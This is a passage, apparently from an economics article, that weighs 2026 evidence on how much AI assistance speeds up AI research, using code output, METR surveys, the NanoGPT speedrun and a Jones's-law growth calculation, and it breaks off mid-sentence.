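Several measurements from 2026 show that AI does a growing amount of research work. Anthropic reported that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

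Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research effort. If coding took half of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, the same project would take 56 per cent as long as before, making the researcher about 1.8 times as productive. Some of the additional code may also be worth less than what people used to write by hand. In early 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, surveyed technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, well below Anthropic's figure.

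METR also used the NanoGPT speedrun to measure how much improvement spending on AI research labour produces. Human contributors' work costs roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent improvement in speed. AI agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that the feedback from running more AI labour is still weak. The agents' results come from a single run on a task that people had already worked on for a long time, so they are weak evidence of how agents would do in a newer field.

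Even this much assistance might accelerate progress too little to be visible, so it would be premature to conclude from steady progress that harder ideas had cancelled out its effect. Suppose that, under Jones's law, effort and efficiency have both been tripling every year, with λ and β both 0.5. AI then makes researchers four times as productive over 18 months. If labour accounts for a third of effort, total effort ends up about 60 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. At the end of the 18 months, efficiency is growing 3.6-fold a year instead of 3-fold.

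That difference is too small to detect with current data, because published estimates of the yearly gain vary by far more. The effect is small because labour is only one input and because growth takes time to respond to faster-growing effort.

A visible acceleration would be hard to interpret too, because compute and staff have been growing quickly. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if progress would speed up without that growth, and no laboratory has stopped adding chips and people for long enough to test this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute. A cheaper alternative is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve little, an AI workforce with fixed compute would soon reach the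 same limit.
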